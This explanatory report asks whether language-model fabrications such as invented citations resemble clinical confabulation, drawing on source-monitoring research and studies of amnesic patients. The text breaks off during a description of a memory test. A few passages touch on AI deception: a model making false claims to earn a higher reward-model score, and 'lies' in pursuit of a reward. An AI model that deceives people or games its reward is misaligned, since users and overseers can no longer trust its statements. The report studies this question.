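# Are AI Fabrications Confabulations? Source Monitoring in People and Language Models

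## What counts as a fabrication, a hallucination and a confabulation?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but they invent some of it, including facts, quotations, court cases and references to papers that don't exist. The AI industry calls these inventions hallucinations, the psychiatric term for seeing or hearing what is not there. Some researchers prefer confabulations, the clinical term for false memories that certain patients sincerely report. A hallucination is a failure of perception, while a confabulation is a failure of memory that often includes a mistake about where the memory came from.

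For a 2025 experiment, an AI model generated a reference to an article by J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022. No such article exists. But when Naddaf and Quill (2026) checked the parts of the reference in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, published in *Nature*, they found that most were real or at least plausible. Schleider does publish on single-session interventions for teenagers and has written with the other two. The volume number matches the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, starts the way the *Annual Review*'s DOIs do, though it leads nowhere.

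Such references are now common in the published literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented ones for 2025 alone.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The choice of token is usually partly random. A number called the random seed fixes the random draws, so the same question can get different answers under different seeds.

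This helps explain the Schleider reference. After "Schleider, J. L.," the names of Schleider's real co-authors are likely continuations, and after the name of the journal, a volume number that fits the year is likely too. No step requires checking a catalogue, and every step can be reasonable even when the result is a reference to a paper that does not exist.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this stage would lead to errors even if every document in that text were true. In post-training, developers turn the text-predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on people's judgements about which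 of two answers is better. Often a second model, the reward model, is trained to imitate those judgements and scores the first model's answers. People sometimes prefer a plausible answer to a correct one, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists this as one source of plausible falsehoods, along with training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

The model's weights hold the knowledge it retained from all this. The context is the text that the model can read while answering, including the user's words, any documents or search results, and the model's own answer so far. The same falsehood can come from either the weights or the context. Pam (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, reposts an account by Ben Williamson, a journal editor who received a submission that cited "Education governance and datafication" as Williamson's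 work. Williamson never wrote it. The librarian aarontay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, later asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a version of that paper. ChatGPT, which could search the web, replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page that cited it. Here the false reference was in the context. With no search and no documents, a model that produced the same reference would have had to build it from its weights.

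A language model turns incoming text into outgoing probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, often thousands of numbers per token at each layer, are the model's activations. Researchers read them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out some property. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, trained a probe to predict from a model's final activations whether its answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe averaged 0.687, and it did worse on questions unlike those it had trained on. A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, in which they add a chosen direction, in effect a fixed list of numbers, to the activations and see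 whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Sorting the words

This report uses "fabrication" as a neutral word for specific false content that a model presents as fact, whatever the cause. Researchers seem comfortable with the word. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred it.

The definition is deliberately wider than the one in some studies. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews and tried to trace all 176 references. They called 35 of them fabricated because no matching publication existed, and classed another 64 as real works with errors, such as a wrong year or a dead DOI. Under the wider definition, an invented DOI is also a fabrication, though a small one,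 even when the paper is real. A popular myth that a model repeats from its training text also counts.

"Error" is wider still and covers anything a model gets wrong, including failures that assert nothing false. A lie requires a speaker who believes a statement to be false and makes it in order to deceive. A hallucination, in the clinical sense, is a perception-like experience with no matching stimulus, and a confabulation is a false memory or account that someone gives without intent to deceive. Five cases, the last four of them made up for the purpose:

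- A model supplies the Schleider reference. This is a fabrication, and a hallucination in the industry's sense. Whether it also resembles a confabulation is the question.
- A user asks for references in order of date, and the model puts a 2021 paper before a 2019 one. This is an error and nothing more.
- An author pads a bibliography with a paper she knows to be imaginary, hoping to impress the reviewers. She is lying.
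- A man alone in a silent room hears a voice call his name. He is hallucinating.
- A patient who has been in hospital for three weeks tells the doctor about yesterday's meeting at the office, and believes it. He is confabulating.

We need to know how a false reference was produced to decide which word applies, because the model, the lying author and someone merely careless could all write exactly the same one. Some of the papers that cite the non-existent Williamson article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and aarontay suspects ordinary human slips, such as running two real papers together. The citing papers are of such poor quality, though, that their dates may be wrong as well. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an analysis of the same phantom article, which found a combination of real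 authors, journals, dates and keywords. A person who half remembers a paper might well produce the same mixture, so the real parts don't show whether a model or a person invented the reference.

The industry term "hallucination" doesn't help here because it has never had a settled meaning. Early researchers used it for text that strayed from a source the model was supposed to follow. It has since come to include factual mistakes and faulty logic, each of which has its own category in the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025). Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had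 done so.

### Conflicting uses of "confabulation"

Language model researchers have given "confabulation" several technical meanings, and the two most carefully stated ones conflict.

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude three other sources of falsehood: misconceptions that a model learned from bad data and repeats consistently, "lies" in pursuit of a reward (the quotation marks are theirs), and systematic failures of reasoning. Their detection method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question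 repeatedly.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that persist across many versions of a question. They put each question to a model in its original form and in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five settings for how it picks tokens. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every answer is wrong but the model admits uncertainty at least once, the case counts as expressed uncertainty. They call the error a confabulation only if every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, and they take this as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. They point out that this label is provisional, because another paraphrase might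 produce the right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, though the reverse can't happen.

Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, which makes the disagreement more striking. It is not total, though:

| How the model answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong under one seed, right under another | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time, never hedged | Confabulation | Confabulation |
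| The same wrong answer every time, never hedged | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

So the sotorasib case, which the first paper uses to introduce the term "confabulation", does not count as one under the second paper's definition. Results about "confabulations" from one paper can't be applied to the other without a check of which questions each included. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can spot scientific mistakes, uses the term more loosely than either paper. It defines confabulation as fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors, and gives the example of replacing "your DNA" with "your RNA". This definition covers only the finished text, not the process that produced it.

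Clinicians call a patient's account a confabulation when it is false and the patient is not trying to deceive anyone, which differs from all of these meanings. It counts whether the patient tells the same false story every day or a new one each morning. Confabulations often fill a gap in memory, so Kim and colleagues have a clinical precedent for stressing missing knowledge, but a gap is only one part of confabulation.

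Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which come in response to a question, from spontaneous ones, which come without any cue. Invented references look like the provoked kind. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten commercial models and found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that had not asked for any, so all the invented references came after a request to cite. Its conclusion that the problem is induced and not intrinsic seems too strong, because a model that offers no references has no chance to invent one, and the result doesn't cover other kinds of invented fact. Linardon and colleagues provide some support for the gap-filling idea. They found that 6% of GPT-4o's references on major depression were fabricated, against 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, two subjects with less material for a model to learn from.

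*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) bases its method for collecting human data on provoked confabulation. People were asked questions they could not answer, and their responses were recorded. One person, answering a question about a type of American retirement account, invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax and described it in correct financial vocabulary. The answer reads much like a model's fabrication. But unlike a confabulating patient, people who make up an answer on request presumably know they are doing it.

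From here on, "confabulation" without qualification has the clinical sense, and any technical sense is marked as such.

### What evidence could decide

Whether AI fabrications are confabulations is too broad a question to test. It contains four narrower questions, whose answers could support different conclusions.

Errors can be classified by whether they concern perception or memory. For a model, reading its context is the closest equivalent to perceiving, and drawing on its weights is the closest equivalent to remembering. The comparison is rough, but it can guide an experiment because researchers control what the context contains. Misreporting a document in the context is more like an error of perception, whereas inventing a paper when the context is empty is more like an error of memory.

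Psychologists use "source monitoring" for the processes by which people work out where a piece of information came from, and "reality monitoring" for the part that separates what they perceived from what they imagined or produced themselves. A source misattribution is a failure of source monitoring, such as taking one's own guess for something one was told. If fabrications resemble confabulations in this respect, models should make such mistakes when an experimenter who knows the true origin of a piece of information asks where it came from. An invented reference is not enough to show this, because the model might be able to label it as a guess.

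A third question is whether the speaker has any sign of the error. The hospital patient in the office meeting example typically has no sign that he can use. In a model, the sign could be low stated confidence, answers that vary between samples, or a pattern that a probe finds in the activations. One of these signs can be present without the others. For example, a probe may detect a pattern that never affects what the model writes.

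Intent to deceive is the hardest to test, because it requires the model to have something like a belief that its statement contradicts. A false reference alone is weak evidence for or against such intent. It would be stronger evidence of deception if the model gave the correct answer in other settings, if its activations indicated that the claim was false while it was making it, and if the false claim brought a benefit, such as a higher score from a reward model.

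## How do people work out where a memory came from?

A person who is sure she took her heart medicine this morning may only have thought about taking it. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give this as an example of a source error that can do real harm. Her memory of the pills may be accurate in every detail, but she is wrong about whether she took them or only imagined taking them.

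The standard explanation of such mistakes comes from the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her collaborators. In 1981 Johnson and Carol Raye set out a theory of reality monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) widened it into the source monitoring framework, which covers every kind of source and so also applies to remembering which of two friends told a joke.

### Inferring the source

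The framework's central claim is that memories carry no label giving their origin, so people have to infer it from whatever features come to mind. In their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell write that a mental experience typically contains no single feature that marks it as dreamed, imagined or perceived.

Some of these features are perceptual, such as a colour or the sound of a voice. Others are contextual, such as the place and time, or emotional. A memory can also contain traces of the mental effort of searching for a word, building up an image or reasoning something out. The framework calls these traces cognitive operations. On average, memories of real events have more perceptual and contextual detail and fewer traces of effort than memories of imagined events.

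These are only averages, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. If the framework is right, people should make more errors when the two kinds of memory are more alike, and they do. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own, which gave the memory more perceptual detail. Removing effort seems to have a similar effect. People have more trouble with reality monitoring for their real dreams than for dreams they deliberately make up, presumably because a real dream takes no effort to produce.

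Memories from inner and outer sources still differ enough to help people tell them apart. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) found that students could tell their own contributions from someone else's more easily than they could tell two other people's apart.

The framework also treats correct and mistaken attributions as products of the same process. Mitchell and MacPherson describe a brain-imaging study in which, when people made source errors, activity typical of the wrong source reappeared in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. On this account, false memories don't require a motive. They arise when a person weighs misleading evidence in her memory in the usual way.

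### The quick judgement and the slow check

People make most source judgements quickly and without deliberation. Suppose someone sees the words "Laurel and" and has to say whether she heard "Hardy" earlier or supplied it herself. The cue brings some features to mind, perhaps including the sound of a voice. She compares them with what she expects a memory of a heard word to be like, giving some features more weight than others. She answers "heard" if the match meets her criterion, which can be strict or lax.

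Each step can fail. If she was distracted when she heard the pair, or absorbed in her own feelings, she may have stored the word without the voice. If she imagined "Hardy" in a voice like the speaker's, she can no longer use the voice to tell the two sources apart. She may also give vividness too much weight, or apply a lax criterion because she has little time or attention.

The second route is slower. She retrieves more information and checks whether the memory is consistent with it and whether the event is plausible. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party, which must be wrong if Frank was out of town that day. Evidence from outside memory, such as an old train ticket, can also show whether the event happened. A 2024 article in Nautilus reports that after researchers told participants that one of their memories was false, only 8% still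 believed the event had happened. Telling people that a memory is false doesn't make it less vivid, so they must have rejected it on other grounds.

People often skip the slow check because they tend to save it for cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. When they do use it, they can only draw on what they retrieve. Someone who has forgotten that Frank was away has no reason to doubt the memory of the party. People are also poor at catching plausible errors this way. In a 1981 experiment by Brewer and Treyens, people who had waited briefly in an office later remembered books, which are common in offices, although this one had none. They tended to forget objects that were there but out of place, such as a skull.

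People can identify the source of a memory more accurately when they have a reason to. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) found in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow* that people were better at identifying the source of imagined items when they got feedback on accuracy rather than speed. The improvement could have come from more careful checking or from a better quick judgement.

### Words perceived and words imagined

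To measure reality monitoring, an experimenter needs to know the true source of every memory. Garrison and colleagues controlled the source by using well-known word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" and "bacon and eggs". Their 45 participants, aged 18 to 35, worked through eight blocks of 24 pairs, half of the blocks on a screen and half through headphones. Some pairs were complete. In the others, three dots or a silence replaced the second word, and the participant had to think of it. Depending on the block, participants then said the whole pair aloud or in their heads.

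In a test after each block, participants saw or heard the first words of the 24 pairs, mixed with 12 new words. For each word, they had four seconds to say whether they had perceived the second word of the pair, imagined it, or not met the pair before.

Participants recognised the pairs they had completed themselves better than the ones they had received whole, scoring 89.8% and 82.8% respectively (the share of old items they recognised, minus the share of new ones they wrongly called old). But recognising an item did not always mean knowing its source. Participants were clearly worse at naming the source of imagined words in the headphone blocks than in the screen blocks. The framework predicts this because a word said silently to oneself resembles a spoken word more than a printed one. Weak memories are unlikely to explain the result, since even in the headphone blocks participants recognised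 the imagined words slightly better than the perceived ones.

They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Psychologists have found this externalising bias many times, in healthy people and in people with schizophrenia.

The size of the bias in this experiment is hard to interpret because Garrison and colleagues counted source mistakes as a share of all errors on each kind of word. The only other possible error was to call an old word new, and participants did this less often with imagined words. That alone raises the share of source mistakes for those words.

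The bias has two main explanations, and both may be right. People may take a little perceptual detail as a sign that something really happened, and imagined words often have some. Or they may assume that they would remember having thought of something themselves, so when they recall no effort, they conclude that it came from outside. This pattern is known as the "it had to be you" effect. The rule works well as long as thinking leaves a trace. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) compare the findings on people with their own tests of AI models and point out that the rule fails for thoughts that come easily, and that related words come very easily.

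### False memories of related words

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure uses thoughts that come to mind this easily. Participants study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "wake", all related to a word that is missing from the list. Here the missing word is "sleep", which researchers call the critical lure. Participants then recall as many of the words as they can, or pick out the ones they studied from a longer list.

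In *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (2026), participants recalled on average 38.7 of the 50 words they had studied (77%) and 2.13 of five critical lures (43%). People who recalled more of the studied words tended to recall fewer lures, so the false memories don't seem to come from some people simply producing more words than others.

*Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (2021), a review, reports that four or five related words are enough to produce the effect, that it can last for weeks or months, and that warning people in advance reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026), in some conditions people recognise the lure as often as a word they studied, and they often report a vivid and highly confident memory of it.

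The usual explanation is that studying "bed" and "tired" makes people think of "sleep", and that they later mistake this thought for a word on the list. This would be a failure of reality monitoring. But the experimenter can't observe whether a participant had the thought, and "sleep" might also seem familiar at the test just because it fits the theme of the list. The lists are therefore excellent evidence that ordinary people have false memories, but weaker evidence than the word pairs of how those memories arise.

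Kirkpatrick noticed the effect in 1894. Students who had heard words such as "thimble" and "knife" later listed "needle" and "fork" as well. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* quotes Kirkpatrick's remark that such words can be "honestly reported" as part of what people experienced. An extra word on a list is a much smaller error than a patient's account of an office meeting that never took place, but in both cases the speaker is wrong without lying.

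### Source amnesia

People can also remember a fact but completely forget where they learned it, which psychologists call source amnesia. To test for it, experimenters teach people invented facts, which they can't have learned elsewhere, and later ask for both the fact and its source. Suppose a woman learns 20 such facts, half from one speaker and half from another. She later recalls 12 and names the right speaker for six of them. She could expect to do as well by guessing between the two speakers, so she apparently remembers nothing about who told her. A more striking error is to recall a fact correctly but attribute it to a source outside the experiment, such as a newspaper. Some patients with brain damage make this error often, but healthy people make it too.

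The false fame experiment shows how such a loss can create a false belief. Participants read a list of names of people who are not famous. Later they see these names mixed with famous names and new non-famous ones, and they often judge the names from the first list to be famous. Those names feel familiar, and participants who no longer connect that feeling with the list take it as a sign of fame.

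The timing of people's judgements also suggests that identifying an item's source takes more information, or a different type, than recognising the item. People made to answer very quickly can tell old items from new ones before they can tell whether they saw or imagined them. Older adults have trouble remembering sources, and Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) raised the possibility that ageing affects memory for sources more than other kinds of memory.

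### Separating discrimination from bias

The percentage of right answers depends both on how well a person can tell the sources apart and on how readily she gives one answer over the other. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that every memory provides some evidence that the person heard the word. Heard words provide more evidence on average, but the distributions for the two sources overlap. The person picks a cut-off and answers "heard" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

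Let *H* be the share of heard words that she calls "heard", and *F* the share of imagined words that she calls "heard". The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.7) is about 0.52. Then:

- Discrimination: d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two distributions, and a value of 0 means that the person can't tell the sources apart. The criterion *c* gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative value means that she answers "heard" on weak evidence. Take two people:

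| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Heard words called "heard" | 70% | 90% |
| Imagined words called "heard" | 30% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05 | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.77 |

The two people discriminate almost equally well but use different cut-offs. Testing only imagined words would make the first person look far better, with 70% right against 40%, while testing only heard words would favour the second, with 90% against 70%. The first person makes both kinds of mistake equally often, but the second makes six times as many externalising errors as errors in the other direction.

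A bias like this can be sensible. If most of the words in an experiment really were heard, a low cut-off would produce more right answers. The bias may also be easier to correct than poor discrimination, because a person can move her cut-off without better evidence.

This simple form of the calculation assumes that both distributions are bell curves of equal width. A share of exactly 0% or 100% gives an infinite *z*, so researchers adjust such scores slightly. The sign of *c* depends on which source the researchers treat as the signal. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard treat self-generated words as the signal, so in their results a negative *c* means a bias towards "I produced it".

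### Why confidence needs its own measure

Neither d′ nor *c* measures whether a person can tell her correct judgements from her incorrect ones. The first person in the table would have a d′ of 1.05 whether she said "completely certain" after every answer or was certain when she was right and hesitant when she was wrong. Only in the second case would her confidence help others decide when to believe her.

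The Type 2 AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Type 1 judgements are about the world, such as whether a word was heard or imagined, while Type 2 judgements are about whether one's own answer is correct. To find the Type 2 AUC, one can compare every right answer with every wrong answer and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. For example, if someone gives three right answers with confidence ratings of 6, 5 and 3, and two wrong ones with ratings of 4 and 2, the right answer has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the Type 2 AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that her confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a value below 0.5 means that she tends to be more confident when she is wrong. If she makes no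 mistakes, the measure is undefined because there are no pairs to compare.

Someone can have a high Type 2 AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Someone who says "99% sure" when right and "95% sure" when wrong has a perfect Type 2 AUC of 1, but if half of her answers are wrong, she is badly overconfident.

Type 2 AUC can also mislead when a test mixes two sources. Suppose the second person in the table is always more confident about words she heard than about words she imagined, and her confidence carries no other information. If the test has equal numbers of each, her Type 2 AUC is about 0.77, only because she gets most of the heard words right and most of the imagined ones wrong. It is 0.5 when calculated separately for each kind of word.

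People's confidence about where a memory came from does not always match their accuracy. Mitchell and MacPherson describe patients with damage to both parietal lobes who judged sources as accurately as other people but with less confidence. Healthy people often have the opposite problem and are highly confident in a wrong answer. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard cite an earlier experiment with word pairs in which people were as certain of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones. Their confidence was a better guide to accuracy for words they had perceived.

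## Why do some patients confabulate?

A 58-year-old woman in a rehabilitation unit in Bern had severe amnesia. An artery near the front of her brain had burst some weeks earlier. One morning she packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse, explaining that her little boy had not eaten yet and she had to look after him. All her children were adults, and she got upset when people told her so. She also walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room.

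Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) describe her case in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*. They also gave her a standard test in which people try to recall a list of words. She confabulated freely about her day but added no false words to the list, and she was usually astonished to hear that she had studied one. A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car showed the opposite pattern. She added 37 false words during the test, where healthy people add about one, but she knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation. Both patterns would be hard to explain if confabulation were a single disorder that varied only in severity.

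### Four forms of confabulation

Clinicians have distinguished kinds of confabulation for more than a century. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, trace the best-known terms to Michael Kopelman, who in 1987 replaced the older categories of "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation with "provoked" and "spontaneous". The newer terms are hard to apply because an examiner can never be certain that nothing they said or did prompted a story, and because "provoked" covers both a wrong word given in a memory test and a false story told in answer to a question.

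Armin Schnider, the neurologist who led the Bern study, later proposed that confabulation takes four forms. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues looked for all four in 29 patients with amnesia.

| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds false items when recalling material in a memory test | The woman whom a car had hit adds 37 words to a list |
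| Momentary confabulations | Makes false statements in conversation or in answer to questions | A woman makes up a story to explain why the hospital must be in another city |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false memories, and is confused about time, place or situation | The woman in Bern packs her suitcase |
| Fantastic confabulations | Tells stories that defy common sense | A man says that a helicopter landed soldiers in his garden to kill him because he is a spy |

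The number of intrusions was unrelated to the other forms of confabulation. Patients who acted on their confabulations usually produced momentary ones too, but some patients produced many momentary confabulations and never acted on them.

Patients may confabulate to defend an earlier false answer. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said correctly that he was married and had four children. Asked how long he had been married, he said four months, when the answer was 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. The essay calls the first false answer a primary confabulation and the second a secondary confabulation.

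Actions are better evidence of belief than words. The woman with the suitcase acted on her confabulation, so she plainly believed it. The patient who placed the hospital in another city described unrealistic plans when asked about her day, but she never acted on them, and Schnider and colleagues could not tell whether she believed what she said.

### Where the damage is

Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, states that patients who act on their confabulations always have damage involving the anterior limbic structures, a group of connected regions towards the front of the brain. The most important of these is the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eye sockets. Common causes of the damage are a burst artery, a head injury and encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Doctors first described the disorder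 in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1.

For confabulation in general, the location of the damage varies more. Caetano and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of confabulating patients had damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, but they also point to patients who confabulate without such damage. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015), Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 brain areas in which damage has preceded confabulation.

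Even in Schnider's narrower claim, "always" may be too strong. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, studied 20 patients who all acted on their confabulations. Several had their main damage outside the frontal lobes, in one case towards the back of the right hemisphere, although scans may miss smaller injuries elsewhere. Orbitofrontal damage is also not enough by itself. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, acknowledges that only a minority of people with the typical damage confuse reality for long. The site of an injury is therefore only a clue to which process has failed.

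### Why patients do not fill every gap

The oldest explanation is that patients make things up to fill gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer. It fits Henry, who had no reliable memory to draw on. It also fits the common-sense view that a chatbot invents a reference as a substitute when it lacks the real one.

To test whether patients fill gaps indiscriminately, Schnider and colleagues mixed 15 ordinary questions, such as "Who is Prince Charles?", with 15 about people, places and words that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?" Patients who do this should answer the made-up questions too.

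Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, amnesic patients who did not act on their confabulations answered 1.1, and those who did answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five patients in the last group took the test, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Two of the five answered no fake questions, while two others answered more than any healthy person did. These results are good evidence that not all patients have an urge to fill gaps, but they only weakly suggest that none do.

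Gianfranco Dalla Barba, a neurologist, similarly asked questions about real times and events that hardly anyone could answer, such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "Who was the President of Mexico in 1975?" Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulating patients tend to answer "I don't know", as healthy people do. Nahum and colleagues found false answers to such questions so rare that they did not analyse them separately. But in 2009 Dalla Barba and a colleague described a patient who did confabulate about such dates, and called the condition "confabulatory hypermnesia".

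Gap-filling still seems to play a part. Nahum and colleagues also used fake questions, and 20 of the 25 patients who took that test answered none of them. But those who did answer them also tended to give more false answers about their own lives (the correlation with the whole interview was 0.69, where 1 is perfect). This doesn't show that embarrassment made them fill gaps. In 1921 the psychiatrist Arnold Pick suggested that the brain might fill gaps in memory automatically, much as it fills in the blind spot in each eye.

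One likely reason a patient would confabulate about yesterday but not about 13 March 1985 is that a question about yesterday brings plenty to mind, such as the office, the usual lunch and the journey home. A question about a random date or Princess Lolita brings up little or nothing. If so, patients confabulate because a wrong memory comes to mind and they mistake it for the right one, not simply because the right one is missing.

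### Failed searching and checking

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch distinguishes two ways of retrieving a memory. A cue can bring a memory to mind automatically, as when a song reminds someone of a holiday. A person can also search for a memory deliberately and check the result, as when working out where she was last Easter, which Moscovitch calls strategic retrieval. He proposes that confabulating patients have lost this second ability and accept the first thing that comes to mind. Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice proposed a similar theory, with separate processes for specifying what to look for, checking whether the result fits and reasoning about whether it is plausible.

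In later work with Asaf Gilboa, Moscovitch's group added a faster check, an immediate feeling that a memory is right or wrong. A patient could therefore confabulate because a false memory feels right from the start, or because the slower checks fail to reject one that feels doubtful. The two kinds of check resemble the quick judgement and slow check of the source monitoring framework.

The best evidence for this theory comes from retellings of well-known stories. When Gilboa and colleagues asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories, those who confabulated added more wrong details than the others. Confusing one day of their lives with another can't explain these errors, because a fairy tale is not an event in anyone's past. A general failure to search and check memory would explain them better.

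But the theory suggests that patients should make mistakes about all sorts of knowledge, and many make them mainly about their own lives. Of the 19 patients Nahum and colleagues interviewed, 18 confabulated about personal events or their present situation, but only five about general knowledge or fixed facts about themselves. Some patients who are deeply confused about reality make no errors about general knowledge. Others confabulate about everything. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome who confabulated about events, personal facts and general knowledge for several weeks.

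### Confused sources

Marcia Johnson also applied the source monitoring framework to confabulation. On this view, patients confabulate when they mistake something they imagined, heard about or did long ago for a memory of a different event.

Many cases fit this description. The patient who added 37 words to a list remembered real words but got their origin wrong. Schnider and colleagues traced most of them to other tests she had taken, sometimes days before. Schnider also reports that confabulating patients may recall things they have only talked about as if they had experienced them, which is a failure of reality monitoring in the strict sense.

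The result that the theory has most trouble explaining came from Johnson's own group. In 1997 Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor compared a confabulating patient with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. All of them did badly on tests of source memory. The study included only one confabulating patient, so it can't settle whether the theory is right, but it shows that a person can have poor source memory without confabulating. Either confabulation requires some other impairment as well, or the tests missed the kind of source memory involved in it.

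### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider's theory concerns only patients who act on their confabulations. Healthy people constantly have memories and daydreams that don't apply to the present, but they rarely act on them by mistake. Schnider proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex normally marks such thoughts as irrelevant, a process called reality filtering. When this process fails, a patient who remembers feeding a small child years ago may believe the child needs feeding this morning.

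The main evidence comes from a picture test that Schnider and colleagues gave twice. In the first run, patients saw a series of 120 drawings, each for two seconds. Eight drawings came up six times each and 72 came up once. For each drawing, patients had to say whether it had already appeared in that run. The right answer was "yes" for the 40 repetitions and "no" for the 80 first appearances. Patients could solve this version by familiarity alone, because any drawing that looked familiar had to be a repetition.

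An hour later, the patients did the test again with the same drawings, but a different eight came up repeatedly. The examiner told them to forget the first run and count only repetitions in the new one. Familiarity no longer helped, because every drawing looked familiar. Patients had to sense whether they had seen a drawing in this run or only in the earlier one.

The score measures how much worse a patient's false alarms became. Let *FP* be the number of first appearances that she wrongly calls repetitions, *Hits* the number of repetitions she correctly recognises, and the small numbers the two runs:

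Temporal context confusion = *FP*₂ / *Hits*₂ − *FP*₁ / *Hits*₁

Suppose a patient has 30 hits in each run, with 3 false alarms in the first and 18 in the second. Her score is 18/30 − 3/30 = 0.5. Dividing by hits adjusts for differences in how well people recognise the drawings and how readily they say "yes".

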